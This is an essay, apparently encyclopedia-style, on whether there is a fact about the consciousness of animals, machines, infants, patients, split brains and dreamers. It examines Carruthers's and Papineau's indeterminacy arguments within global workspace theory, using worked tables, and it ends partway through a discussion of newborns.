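# If there is no fact about whether animals and machines are conscious, is there one about infants, patients, split brains and dreamers?

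## What it means to say there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious

A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, or in other words if there is something it is like to be that creature. Pains, tastes, moods and seeing colours are all experiences in this sense. Healthy human adults plainly have them, and almost everyone thinks plants do not. People hesitate or disagree about a large group in between, in which *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* (Chin, 2015) includes octopuses, fish, frogs, late-stage human foetuses and some patients in a vegetative state.

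Most people who argue about whether animals and machines are conscious assume there is an answer. They think an octopus either has experiences or doesn't, and that the difficulty is finding out which. Some philosophers, among them Peter Carruthers and David Papineau, deny that there is any such fact about octopuses, and Papineau extends the denial to humanlike machines. Critics reply that the same reasoning would also rule out facts about the consciousness of newborn babies, minimally conscious patients, people with split brains and dreamers, and perhaps of every human being.

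The dispute concerns only phenomenal consciousness, and "conscious" has that sense throughout. Carruthers (2017), in *The problem of animal consciousness*, distinguishes it from being awake and from mere perception, since much human perception is unconscious. It also differs from self-consciousness, which requires a concept of oneself. Chin notes that many researchers credit newborns, monkeys and dogs with experience but not with that concept.

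### Ignorance, borderline cases and missing facts

The claim that nobody knows whether octopuses are conscious is about human knowledge, and it may stop being true next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* gives a similar example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, but can weigh and measure him and calculate his body mass index. Some ignorance may be permanent because no instrument or argument could ever establish the fact, but it is still ignorance because there is a fact that people don't know.

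A borderline case is one to which a word neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. A man with thinning hair, for example, may be neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald. People who can see every hair on his head still hesitate, disagree or change their minds. Chin points out that calling him borderline does not commit anyone to saying there is no fact about whether he is bald, because philosophers explain borderline cases in at least four ways. Speakers may never have settled exactly what the word "conscious" applies to, in which case "octopuses are conscious" is neither true nor false until they do. What the word applies to may change with the conversation. The world itself may be vague here. Or, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds about vague words in general, the word may already have an exact boundary that people cannot locate. The octopus would then fall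 on one side of that boundary, and calling it borderline would mean that we have a special kind of ignorance about which side.

To say there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious is to say that the question has no true answer, so even someone who knew everything else about the creature could not discover one. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, says that even an all-knowing God could not answer such a question. He also warns that a question may have an answer even if nobody can find it, unless human concepts can never apply beyond the evidence humans can get, an assumption he rejects. Anyone who denies that there is a fact about whether octopuses are conscious therefore needs a reason beyond our inability to find out. Most of the reasons offered concern how the word "conscious", or the concept behind it, gets its meaning.

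### Whale oil

A word is semantically indeterminate when its use and meaning do not settle whether it applies to a given case. Papineau borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which an Arctic people has a traditional word for whale oil and then encounters a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. The word applies to the new product if it means anything with the right look and use, but not if it means a substance with a certain chemistry or biological origin. Until the product arrived, both readings picked out exactly the same oil, so nobody had needed to choose between them, and earlier usage may not have settled which was correct. Papineau concludes that there is no fact about whether the new product is whale oil, so no chemical analysis could settle the question.

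Baldness raises a different problem from whale oil. Everyone agrees that baldness depends on hair, and the only problem is where to put the cut-off. Varzi (2003) observes in *Vagueness* that linguistic practice specifies no exact number of hairs. With "whale oil", usage leaves open which kind of property the term stands for, and there is no scale on which the petroleum product could be, say, sixty per cent of the way to being whale oil.

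Many words have a problem that falls in between. Égré (2026), in an encyclopedia article also called *Vagueness*, gives the example of "intelligent", which covers several qualities but doesn't settle which of them matter or how to weigh them against each other. "Conscious" seems to have this problem when applied to an octopus, whose brain and behaviour resemble a conscious human's in some respects and differ in others. A machine that was organised and worked like a human brain, but was made of silicon, would be closer to the whale oil case.

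To reason with unsettled words, philosophers use precisifications, which are permissible ways of making a word exact. A claim is definitely true if it is true on all the precisifications, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and unsettled if it is true on some and false on others. Suppose that "whale oil" has just two precisifications and that there are three barrels, containing the old oil, the petroleum product and seawater.

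| Claim | If "whale oil" means oil from whales | If it means oil with the right look and use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old barrel holds whale oil | True | True | Definitely true |
| The petroleum barrel holds whale oil | False | True | Unsettled |
| The seawater barrel holds whale oil | False | False | Definitely false |
| The petroleum barrel holds whale oil or it does not | True | True | Definitely true |

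The last row applies to consciousness. David Chalmers, whom Chin quotes, insists that either there is something it is like to be a mouse or there is not. Someone who denies that there is a fact about mice can agree, because the whole sentence is true on every precisification, although neither half is true on all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of this device object that a sentence that would be true on every precisification is not thereby true before anyone has made it precise.

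Not every way of sharpening a word is permissible. Nobody may sharpen "whale oil" so that it covers seawater, for example. Much of the argument about human cases depends on whether anyone may sharpen "conscious" so that it leaves out newborn babies.

Gaps in how we use a word do not always mean gaps in the facts. People used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry, and chemists later discovered, rather than decided, what it covered. Water is a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whatever our words, and whose boundaries science can discover. If consciousness is a natural kind too, there may be a fact about the cases that usage leaves open. Researchers who could not tell which kind it was would then be ignorant of a fact that exists, as Simon remarks in his review of Carruthers's book *Human and Animal Minds*. Deflationists hold that once someone knows the physical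 and functional facts about a mind (what it is made of and what its states do), no further fact about consciousness remains. On their view, asking whether the creature is really conscious would then be like asking whether the petroleum product, now fully analysed, is really whale oil.

### The workspace, its consumers and first-person concepts

Much of the dispute takes place within global workspace theory, a scientific theory that the psychologist Bernard Baars originated and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed. According to the theory, the mind contains many specialised processes that run largely in isolation, and a global workspace that broadcasts selected information to many parts of the mind at once. The theory holds that consciousness is this broadcasting. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the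 example of trying to recall ancient Chinese philosophers. The search itself is not conscious, but once the name Zhuangzi comes to mind, the person can say it, type it, reason from it or picture the man.

Entry into the workspace seems to be abrupt. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* describes a computer model from 2005 in which very short stimuli caused a brief pulse in the areas nearest the input, while stimuli longer than a threshold set off widespread, self-sustaining activity, which researchers call "ignition". The theory has had mixed results in the laboratory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested it against a rival on 256 participants. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the ignition that the theory predicts in the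 front of the brain when a stimulus disappears did not appear, and the rival's central prediction also failed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if the workspace theory is correct, engineers might easily make artificial language agents conscious, if they are not conscious already.

Ignition fits well with the idea that consciousness is all-or-nothing, so that a state is either definitely conscious or definitely not. Experience can still be faint or confused. A patient going under an anaesthetic may hear only a mumble of voices, but Carruthers (2020) says in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that there is definitely something it is like to have such an experience.

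A mind's consumer systems are the parts that receive what the workspace broadcasts. In a healthy adult they include planning, memory, speech and thought about one's own states. Babies and other animals have some of these systems, or simpler versions of them. The theory in outline does not specify which consumer systems a creature must have for broadcasting to count as consciousness. Baars and Dehaene think that many animals are conscious, and Black (2020), in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness*, reads them as assuming a core set of consumers that humans share with many other species. Carruthers starts from the full human set, which is much of the reason his conclusions differ from theirs.

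A phenomenal concept is a first-person way of thinking about one's own experience, as in "a state like this". Papineau compares it to quotation: the thought has the form "that experience: —", and the thinker fills the blank with the experience itself or a memory of it. A person with toothache can think about the pain in this way while knowing nothing about nerves. On the usual account, reasoning alone cannot lead from such a concept to a description of the brain or of what the state does, or back again. (Black thinks that this goes too far, and that experience reveals some of its own functional structure.) Whether a monkey has "a state like this" depends on which respects matter and how close the likeness must be. If the concept came only from the thinker's own case, it may contain nothing that settles this.

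### The objection from human cases

The objection from human cases is that any argument that there is no fact about whether animals and machines are conscious also implies that there is none for some or all humans. Black raises this objection against Carruthers in particular.

1. If a creature resembles the clear cases of consciousness in some respects and differs from them in others, and neither the use of the word "conscious" nor anything in nature settles which respects count, then there is no fact about whether that creature is conscious.
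2. Animals and machines are in this position, so there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
3. Some humans, and perhaps all of them, are in the same position.
4. Therefore there is no fact about whether those humans are conscious.

So far this shows only that the animal and human cases must be treated alike. To refute the denial, a critic must add that there plainly is a fact about, say, whether a newborn feels the needle during an injection, and infer that something in the first two steps is wrong. Defenders of the denial can look for something that settles the human cases but not the animal ones, or they can accept that there is no fact about the human cases either. Carruthers accepts this for infants, young children and some adults with brain damage.

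How serious the objection is depends on which humans it applies to. It applies most easily to infants and patients, because they differ from healthy adults in many of the same ways that animals do. A baby cannot talk, a person with severe aphasia has lost much of their language, and a minimally conscious patient may have little memory or ability to plan.

People with split brains have the usual consumer systems, but surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of their brains, generally to treat epilepsy. Information available to one half may therefore not reach the other. Hardly anyone doubts that such a person has experiences, but there may be no fact about whether a particular state is one of those experiences, or whether the head contains one subject or two.

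Dreamers are harder to set aside as unusual, because the same people are clear cases of consciousness when awake. If there is no fact about whether someone is conscious while dreaming, then ordinary people are in that condition for part of the night, and they can normally report on it only after waking.

The last step extends the argument to every adult. No two people have exactly the same cognitive capacities, so Black argues that Carruthers's reasoning would leave each person with only one clear case of consciousness, their own. That would be the most damaging result, because the scientific evidence about consciousness comes largely from comparing the reports of many adults on the assumption that all of them are conscious.

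Four views differ on these cases. Carruthers holds that there are definite facts about healthy adults but none about animals, infants or some patients. Papineau holds that the word "conscious" works well enough for normal humans but is unsettled beyond them. A third view is that for humans too, there is sometimes no fact about whether they are conscious. A fourth is that there are facts about infants, patients and animals alike, whether or not anyone can discover them. This may be because consciousness goes with a core broadcasting mechanism that many animals definitely have, a possibility that Birch (2020) regards as still open in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*.

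## Carruthers's view: definite facts about adults, none about animals, infants or some patients

Peter Carruthers has changed his mind about animals twice. In *Why the Question of Animal Consciousness Might Not Matter Very Much* (2005), he doubted that many animals were phenomenally conscious, because he then held that a state is conscious only if the creature can have thoughts about it. He later adopted the global workspace theory and at first took it to mean that consciousness is very widespread among animals, as he recalls in *Reducing the Phenomenal* (2020). In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), he gave up both views and argued that there is no fact about whether any animal is conscious.

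He does not seem to have changed his mind since. The University of Maryland's list of his papers on consciousness ends with "Stop caring about consciousness" (2020). He wrote a handbook chapter on responsibility and consciousness with Matt King in 2022, and his latest book (announced in the university's *New book from Peter*, 2025) is about how mental states explain actions. This fits his advice in his 2020 blog posts, where he said the main moral of *Human and Animal Minds* was to set consciousness aside and move on to more important matters.

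### Broadcast content and its threshold

Carruthers identifies consciousness with globally broadcast nonconceptual content. Content is nonconceptual when it is finer-grained than the categories a person thinks with. For example, most people can see that two reds differ without having a concept for either shade. When a guest hears the words "You are welcome in my home", the workspace broadcasts their meaning along with the speaker's accent, timbre and loudness. Carruthers's post *The Global Workspace* (2020) counts only the fine-grained content as part of what it is like to hear the sentence. The meaning can at most influence that experience without being part of it.

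His evidence comes from experiments in which the stimulus stays the same and only awareness changes. In some, researchers flash a faint image and then another that masks it, so that people notice the first on only about half of the trials. In others, they show each eye a different picture, and the viewer sees first one and then the other. Brain activity spreads widely when the person sees the picture and stays local when they do not, even if they have no response to make. Carruthers admits that, strictly speaking, these results show only which processes accompany consciousness. He thinks that anyone with principled reasons for rejecting qualia may go further and say that consciousness is the broadcasting.

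Carruthers rejects qualia, understood as intrinsic felt properties of experience that no physical or functional description captures. He agrees that if they existed, there would be a fact about which animals had them. He thinks people believe in them because of how phenomenal concepts work. Someone looking at a rose can think that there could be a being physically and functionally identical to them that lacked *this*. (Philosophers call such a being a zombie.) According to Carruthers, people can think this only because "this" has no conceptual connection to any description of brains or functions, so the thought does not show that experience has an extra property.

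The denial that there are facts about animal consciousness therefore depends on a claim about human consciousness. *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* (Barcellos, 2025) repeats Birch's summary that if the workspace theory is a correct and fully reductive account of human consciousness, there is no fact about whether any non-human is conscious. Someone who believes in qualia can accept all of the laboratory evidence and still reject the conclusion about animals.

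Carruthers rejects the philosopher Daniel Dennett's comparison of consciousness to "fame in the brain" because fame comes in degrees, while he thinks consciousness, like ignition, is all-or-nothing. He grants that the threshold for ignition is sharp only relative to what people can discriminate.

Rolls (2020), in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, asks how global a workspace must be before consciousness is suddenly present. For a healthy adult, Carruthers can point to the threshold at which the brain switches from local to widespread activity. That answer does not help with other species, because even if a monkey's brain switched just as abruptly, there would still be a question about whether the systems that receive the broadcast are enough like human ones.

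Those systems vary widely. Carruthers counts among them lasting emotional reactions and executive function, a set of abilities such as choosing and inhibiting actions, forming intentions for the future, directing attention and searching memory. Each of these can be more or less complex, and a species may do well on some and badly on others. According to Simon, the book finds a central workspace in many species, along with some reasoning and self-control. But it argues that thinking about one's own mind depends on being able to think about other minds, and there is little evidence of that ability outside the primates.

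Carruthers now faces a mismatch, because consciousness does not come in degrees but resemblance to human broadcasting does. He could give up the workspace theory. Barcellos explains that he keeps it because he sees no mismatch in the human case, where he thinks the theory explains everything that needs explaining. He concludes instead that there is no fact about consciousness outside the human case.

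### The negative semantic argument

Carruthers gives two arguments for this conclusion. The first, which appears in *The Negative Semantic Argument* and the book, is that nothing about our concepts settles how much like a human a creature must be to count as conscious.

1. People pick out consciousness with phenomenal concepts, in thoughts of the form "a state like this".
2. In a healthy adult, these concepts refer to globally broadcast nonconceptual content.
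3. Animals have states that resemble this content in different respects and to different extents.
4. Nothing in the way anyone uses a phenomenal concept settles which respects count or how much resemblance is enough.
5. Nothing else settles it either.
6. Therefore there is no fact about whether those states are conscious.

The fifth step needs the most defence. Chemistry helps to settle what "water" covers, and people who say "arthritis" will generally accept correction from a doctor. Carruthers argues in *Reducing the Phenomenal* that phenomenal concepts are private and work differently. Someone who attends to an experience and thinks "this" is neither deferring to experts or public rules nor trying to name whatever underlying property science may find. What the concept covers then depends on how its owner is disposed to classify things. Simon replies that a concept may pick out a natural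 kind even if nobody using it intends that.

Carruthers rejects several ways of drawing a boundary that might seem to settle which creatures are conscious. Counting every nonconceptual content as conscious would include masked images that nobody sees and the visual signals that guide a reaching hand without awareness, which are standard examples of unconscious perception. Saying that animals are conscious to the degree that they resemble humans would conflict with his claim that consciousness has no degrees. It would also require a single scale of resemblance with a zero point, and he thinks there is no such scale for science to discover.

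A more promising proposal is to call an animal's state conscious if it is more like human conscious experience than like human unconscious processing. Carruthers compares this to defining red as any shade closer to central red than to central yellow. But central blue would serve just as well for the contrast. Unconscious processing in humans includes habits, sleepwalking, unattended sights and the fast control of movement. An animal's state might resemble conscious experience more than it resembles one of these but less than it resembles another. Animals may also have unconscious states that resemble nothing in humans. And the proposal assumes that there is a correct way to measure similarity, which is what is in dispute.

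Scientists could agree on a boundary, but Carruthers says they would be stipulating where consciousness begins, not discovering it. Asked whether his view makes "conscious" ambiguous or vague, he denied both and suggested "a sort of indeterminacy, perhaps". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* likewise distinguishes his position from the view that there are a few borderline cases. It groups him with the deflationary materialists, whose views imply that whole classes of creatures have no definite status.

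One reader of the posts, Eric Thomson, suspected that Carruthers was confusing what people can know with what is the case. If cats are conscious but the peculiarities of phenomenal concepts prevent anyone from finding out, Thomson said, we should accept that there is a fact we cannot know. Carruthers answered that this counts against him only if experience is a property beyond everything that can be described from outside. This fairly answers the charge of confusion, because his argument concerns what fixes the meaning of a thought, not the evidence for it. But it also means that the argument has little force for anyone who does not already accept his reductive account of human experience.

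### A monkey, a one-year-old and a patient

The choice of what to count can change the result, as the scores below illustrate. They are invented, and Carruthers gives none. Each score rates how closely one of three consumer systems resembles a healthy adult's, which gets 10. The patient is an adult who still speaks and reflects fairly well after a brain injury but has lost most of their memory and ability to plan.

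The first weighting gives 80 per cent of the total to speech and reflection and 10 per cent to each of the other systems. The second gives 20 per cent to speech and reflection and 40 per cent to each of the others.

| | Speech and reflection | Planning | Long-term memory | Total if speech and reflection count for 80% | Total if they count for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
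| Brain-damaged adult | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| One-year-old | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Monkey | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2.2 | 5.8 |

When speech and reflection are weighted most heavily, the patient is closest to the healthy adult, followed by the child and then the monkey. Weighting planning and memory most heavily reverses the order. If the boundary for consciousness is set at 5, the patient is the only one of the three that counts as conscious under the first weighting, and the monkey is the only one under the second.

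The one-year-old, by contrast, falls below 5 on both weightings, but the boundary need not be at 5. If it were at 3, the child and the patient would be above it on both weightings, while the monkey would still be above it on only one. The result therefore depends on how we weight the systems and where we put the boundary, and on Carruthers's view the concept of "a state like this" determines neither.

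The healthy adult scores 10 on any weighting, so Carruthers can say there are facts about whether adults are conscious but none about monkeys or infants. Real cases would be more complicated than the table, since planning involves several abilities and there are several kinds of memory. Adding more columns would give people more weights to disagree about. It would help only if there were some reason, independent of our concepts, to think one column mattered and the others didn't.

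### The counterfactual test

The negative argument leaves open what it would mean for a monkey to have "a state like this". In *The Positive Semantic Argument* (2020), Carruthers proposes an answer and then argues that, on this answer, there is no fact about whether animals have such a state.

Carruthers begins with someone moving to a new city who sees a neighbourhood and exclaims that this is the sort to live in. They may be responding to a mixture of things, some of which they could not name. He suggests that another neighbourhood is also of this sort if a person with exactly the same dispositions to judge would say so after seeing it. This doesn't depend on a hidden essence of neighbourhoods or on an expert's opinion.

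He treats phenomenal concepts in the same way. Suppose that Anna attends to her experience of a red tomato, thinks of it as "a state like this", and wonders whether some creature has such states. On Carruthers's account, her thought that it does is true if the following conditional is true:

> If the creature's mind had the dispositions that underlie Anna's use of "this", they would lead it to judge that some of its own states are like this.

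Philosophers call this kind of conditional counterfactual because it concerns what would happen if things were different. Suppose first that the creature is Ben, another healthy adult. He can already notice his own experiences and think about them as "this", so imagining him with Anna's dispositions changes little about him. Looking at the tomato, he would judge that he was in a state like this. The conditional is true, so Ben is conscious.

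Now suppose the creature is a monkey. To have Anna's dispositions, it would need to be able to think explicitly and reflectively about its own perceptual states, which Carruthers thinks monkeys cannot do. Anna would have to imagine an animal with a much more human mind, and that animal's judgments would not answer her question about the monkey as it is. Carruthers concludes that nobody can evaluate the conditional for an actual monkey, and that there is therefore no fact about whether monkeys have states like Anna's.

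The comparison with neighbourhoods is weaker here than it looks. A visitor can judge a second neighbourhood without altering it, because the visitor is separate from it. In the monkey's case, Carruthers puts the judge inside the thing to be judged, which creates the difficulty. He could instead have asked whether Anna would recognise the monkey's states as like her own if she were somehow aware of them. Simon mentions that Carruthers refined his test from a version of this question. Carruthers might answer that Anna can be aware of states in this first-person way only if her own mind has them, in which case they are no longer the monkey's. But he would need a separate argument for that, which the neighbourhood example does not supply.

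Simon argues that the test also goes wrong for a goldfish. The smallest change that would give a goldfish Anna's dispositions would also give it a global workspace and a human ability to reflect, so the altered fish would judge, correctly, that it had experiences. The actual goldfish would then count as conscious under the test too, whatever was going on in its head. Simon says this makes the test too easy to pass.

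The result is also unstable for a particular state, such as the goldfish's perception of a shadow overhead. There may be several equally small ways of altering the fish, only some of which would bring that perception into the new workspace. Nothing makes one alteration the right one to consider, so nothing settles whether the actual perception is conscious. Simon finds it unclear whether Carruthers accepts these results or thinks they show that the question about goldfish makes no sense, but on either reading there is no fact about whether the goldfish is conscious.

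A reader of the posts asked whether this shows only that monkeys and infants lack a *concept* of consciousness, since they might lack the concept and still be conscious. Carruthers replied that the concept is first-personal and that the question gets its meaning from the counterfactual conditional. This reply mostly restates the test. Most people would say that a creature can have a headache without being able to think about its headaches, so they will need an independent reason to accept a test that cannot be applied to such a creature. Another reader asked why the reasoning should stop at animals. A lake cannot have Anna's dispositions without ceasing to be a lake, so if that were enough to show that there is no fact about whether something is conscious, there would be no fact about lakes either. Carruthers would need another reason to say that lakes are definitely not conscious, presumably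 that they have nothing resembling a workspace.

Barcellos points out that the positive argument, unlike the negative one, does not assume that consciousness is all-or-nothing. This is an advantage, because someone who thinks that experience fades in by degrees could reject the negative argument but would still have to say what is wrong with the test.

Barcellos also presses an objection from Birch that applies to both arguments. Carruthers holds that a thinker's intentions determine what a phenomenal concept refers to, and he uses this to rule out natural kinds. But when people think about a pain as "this", they seem to mean how it feels, not information broadcast around the brain. If intentions determine reference, the concept would seem to refer to the sort of felt property that Carruthers says does not exist. Otherwise, he can no longer exclude natural kinds on the grounds that nobody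 intends to refer to one. Carruthers could reply that people may intend to refer to a feeling without knowing what it is, just as they can point to a stain without knowing that it is ink. That would save his account of human experience, but it would also allow that what the concept covers depends partly on the thing's real nature.

### What he concedes about humans

Neither argument depends on the creature's species. Simon reports that Carruthers extends his conclusion (pages 179 to 183 of the book) to humans who lack the full broadcasting architecture, such as infants and people with severe cognitive impairments.

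He was more direct in 2020, in a reply below *The Negative Semantic Argument*. A reader had asked about three kinds of patient: people whose injuries leave them unable to understand or use language, people who can no longer introspect after damage to the front of the brain, and people with akinetic mutism, who are awake but hardly move or speak. We tend to regard all of them as conscious, the reader observed, if they show any ability to perceive their surroundings. Carruthers answered that what we tend to think has no bearing on the matter. There is no fact, he wrote, about consciousness in "human infants / young children and some brain-damaged adults". His reason was that the best theory applies to these people only in degrees, while consciousness cannot come in degrees. (Simon asks how this fits with the claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing in humans.)

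If Carruthers is right, it is neither true that a newborn is having a painful experience nor true that it is having no experience. Someone who operated on infants without an anaesthetic because they thought infants were not conscious would be wrongly assuming that there is a fact about this, and so would someone who insisted that infants were conscious.

He does not say exactly whom the concession covers. He gives no age at which there starts to be a fact about a child, saying only that the conditional comes out true for a "normal fairly mature human", and he does not specify which patients he has in mind. His two arguments may give different answers about patients, although he does not discuss this. A woman who has lost her language but can still think about her own experiences seems to pass the counterfactual test, in which case she is definitely conscious. Yet she has lost one of the main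 systems that receive the broadcast in a healthy adult, and the negative argument gives no way of telling whether the remaining systems are enough. Neither argument gives good grounds for saying that a patient who can no longer introspect is definitely conscious. For children, the test suggests that there starts to be a fact when they learn to think about their own experiences. They presumably learn this gradually, so there will be no exact moment at which the change happens.

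Carruthers says that none of this matters "in the slightest". Psychologists can study many features of an infant's mind, such as what the infant perceives, remembers and wants, and how closely its mind resembles an adult's. He thinks someone who knew all of these things would know everything about the infant's mind. He says the same of animals. He even sees no special reason for biologists to study animals' global workspaces rather than the systems that guide their movements, even though the human counterparts of those systems work unconsciously.

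Parents and doctors may care more about whether a child is suffering than about completing psychology. On Oxford University Press's blog, Carruthers argues that we can sympathize with a creature by understanding from the outside what it wants and suffers, without having to imagine its experience. But Simon notes that the book defends this only as one reasonable view. Anyone who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels would have to accept that there is sometimes no fact about whether an infant's pain is bad. So the concession is harmless only for people who share Carruthers's account of experience and do not base their ethics on experience.

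### A machine that talks about its own states

Some supporters of the workspace theory have long been open to conscious machines. Dehaene and two colleagues argued in 2017 that such machines are possible, as Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). Carruthers devised his test for animals, so applying it to machines is an inference.

A machine might describe its own states as fluently as any adult, and might say that it can conceive of a zombie version of itself, identical in every respect except for lacking *this*. The test is whether the machine could have the dispositions that underlie a human's use of "this" without becoming a different sort of mind, not whether it can produce such sentences.

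Suppose the machine has fine-grained perceptual states, a workspace broadcasts them to the same range of systems as in a healthy adult, and the machine's talk about "this" comes from thinking about those states. Then giving it a human's dispositions would change nothing important, and the conditional would be true. The machine would be definitely conscious, even though there would be no fact about a monkey or a one-year-old child. Carruthers comes close to saying this when he discusses zombies. He writes in a reply to Thomson that if a creature matches him in function and representation and has first-person concepts for its broadcast states, that is reason enough to think it has whatever he has. Barcellos reports that Carruthers states the theory mainly in cognitive terms and not in terms of particular neurons, so being made of silicon should not by itself disqualify the machine.

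A second machine might produce the same sentences without having any perceptual states for them to describe, because it had learned from human writing how people talk about their experiences. To give this machine Anna's dispositions, an engineer would have to add both the states and the ability to think about them. As with the monkey, the question would then be about a different mind, so the test would establish no fact about the machine as it stands. Carruthers's theory might still give a definite answer, because if consciousness is broadcast nonconceptual content and the machine has no such content, it is not conscious.

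Many possible machines would fall between these two. One might broadcast information from a camera to its planning and speech systems but have little long-term memory, or describe its own states correctly only some of the time. The negative argument would apply to it as it does to animals, because the concept of "a state like this" does not determine how many of the human systems a machine needs in order to have one. Its fluency would not settle the matter, since the machine that had only learned to imitate human talk would be just as fluent.

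## Papineau's view: the word "conscious" is unsettled beyond normal humans

By Carruthers's test, a silicon machine with the full organisation of a human mind would definitely be conscious. David Papineau argues that there is no fact about whether such a machine is conscious, because too many properties fit what people report about their experiences. His argument does not assume that consciousness is all-or-nothing or depend on what a creature would judge if its mind were different. Papineau (2002) made this case at length in *Prospects for the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Thinking about Consciousness*, and published a shorter version the next year.

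### Too many candidates

Papineau, a materialist, thinks pain must be some material property, because otherwise it could not affect what the body does. To find out which property it is, scientists have to rely on people who can say when they are in pain. They look for a property that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever people deny it. Brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains fails this test, because people report other pains without it. Activity that pains share with sensations of heat also fails, because it occurs in people who say they are not in pain.

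The method sometimes produces surprises, as when patients who take morphine for a pain report that they still feel it but no longer mind. But Papineau thinks the method can never narrow the candidates to one. Suppose scientists find a physical property that passes the test perfectly, such as certain chemical events in certain cells. Those events also form a pattern of causes and effects, which someone could describe without mentioning cells or chemicals. Every human who has the physical property also has the pattern, so the pattern passes the test just as well.

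A pinprick would hurt a silicon duplicate with exactly the same pattern as a human being if pain is that pattern, but not if pain is the physical property. Asking the duplicate wouldn't help, because its organisation is the same as ours and it would say "I am in pain" in either case. A researcher who took its word would already be assuming that pain is the pattern.

There are more than two candidates, because scientists can describe the pattern in terms of physiology, neurons or computation, and each description picks out a different property. Some philosophers also think that experience is a kind of representation, and that what a state represents depends on its owner's past dealings with the world. On that view, a perfect physical copy of a person that formed by chance in a swamp might feel nothing, because it has no past. For consciousness in general, Papineau adds a choice between properties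 that involve only attention and properties that involve higher-order thoughts, meaning thoughts about one's own mental states.

Birch (2022) attributes to Ned Block the view that one of these candidates is the right one and that we will never know which. Papineau rejects this view because he thinks that a phenomenal concept refers to whatever it tracks, or has the biological function of tracking, and that it tracks human experience. Since the candidates all occur together in humans, anyone who tracks one of them tracks them all. Nothing about the concept makes it refer to one in particular, just as nothing settled the meaning of "whale oil" before the petroleum product arrived.

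Most people still want to know whether the pinprick *really* hurts the duplicate, though nobody wants to know whether the petroleum is really whale oil. Papineau's explanation, in *Theories of Consciousness*, is that imagining a pain produces a faint copy of it, while thinking about nerve fibres does not. A description of the nerves therefore seems to leave the pain out, and people come to think that pain is something extra, which the duplicate must either have or lack. Like Carruthers's argument, Papineau's has no force against someone who believes in this extra property for other reasons.

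### Octopuses and cats

Birch applies the argument to animals. He supposes that scientists eventually agree on a functional property that goes with consciousness in humans, such as entry into a global workspace, and on the neuronal mechanism that produces it. The mechanism very probably depends on the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved after the ancestors of mammals split from other lineages. A bird, fish or octopus may therefore have the function without the mechanism, as the silicon duplicate does.

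Cats are a harder case for Papineau. He thinks our concept of consciousness is too imprecise to settle whether it covers them, according to *No way in to Moggy's mind* (Times Higher Educational Supplement, 2003), Susan Blackmore's review of his book. But Birch leaves open the possibility that all mammals share the neuronal mechanism. If they do, and if cats also have the function, then cats are conscious whether the word refers to the mechanism or the function. To keep the question unsettled, Papineau would then have to rely on a different pair of candidates, such as attention and higher-order thought.

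### Why ordinary adults are supposed to be safe

Papineau argues that scientists can trust other people's reports even if they cannot trust the duplicate's. His reason is that normal humans are physically alike in the relevant respects, and that if materialism is true, beings alike in those respects have the same experiences. He gives the same reply to the old worry that one person may see green where another sees red. This is conceivable, but we have good reason to think it does not happen.

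Because of the same likeness, the indeterminacy does not arise for ordinary adults. When a healthy woman burns her hand, she has all the candidate properties, so "she is in pain" is true whichever of them "pain" refers to.

Being human does not guarantee that there is a fact about whether someone is in pain. Papineau imagines a person with brain damage whose pain mechanisms have been replaced by silicon ones with the same structure. He calls this person "unequivocally a human being", but says that the person's reports of pain are worth no more to science than the duplicate's. His point is about evidence, but a conclusion about the facts follows from the rest of his argument. The patient has the pattern without the physical property, so there is no fact about whether a pinprick hurts. If the rest of the brain is normal, only the pains are unsettled. The patient is still definitely conscious,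 because sights and sounds are unaffected.

In his other example, which involves no surgery, scientists discover that the pain mechanisms of men and women carry out the same computations with somewhat different arrangements of neurons. Women could still trust other women's reports of pain, but they could not rule out that men were talking about something else, since pain might depend on the arrangement of neurons rather than on the computation.

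Papineau only supposes this, but it makes his confidence about ordinary adults depend on a claim about brains that neuroscience could overturn. No two brains are identical, so he also needs a reason to treat the details people share as the relevant ones.

The example also raises a difficulty about whose reports to start from. Scientists who start from the reports of both sexes will rule out the female arrangement of neurons, because many people report pain without it, but those who start from women's reports alone will not. Papineau cannot settle this by counting all human reports, because the person with the silicon device is human too, and counting that person's reports would rule out the physical property and leave the pattern.

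### A newborn and an injured brain

What follows is an inference from Papineau's argument, because his 2003 paper does not discuss newborns and the only person with brain damage it describes is the one with the silicon device. He says that because vervet monkeys cannot report their experiences, research on their brains and behaviour sheds no immediate light on whether they have any. Newborns cannot report their experiences either, so the same applies to them. A newborn also seems to have only some of the candidate properties. It can attend to a face or a voice, but presumably it has no thoughts about its own mental states.

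The table uses three simplified candidates for what "conscious" stands for. Its entries for newborns, cats and octopuses are based on the assumption that they can attend to things but cannot think about their own states. It also includes an adult whose attention depends on a silicon implant, added because Papineau's own patient has a replacement only for pain.

| | Attention produced by mammalian brain tissue | Attention in any material | Thoughts about one's own states | Conscious? |
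|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Definitely |
| Adult with the implant | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Silicon duplicate | No | Yes | Yes | Unsettled |
| Newborn | Yes | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Octopus | No | Yes | No | Unsettled |
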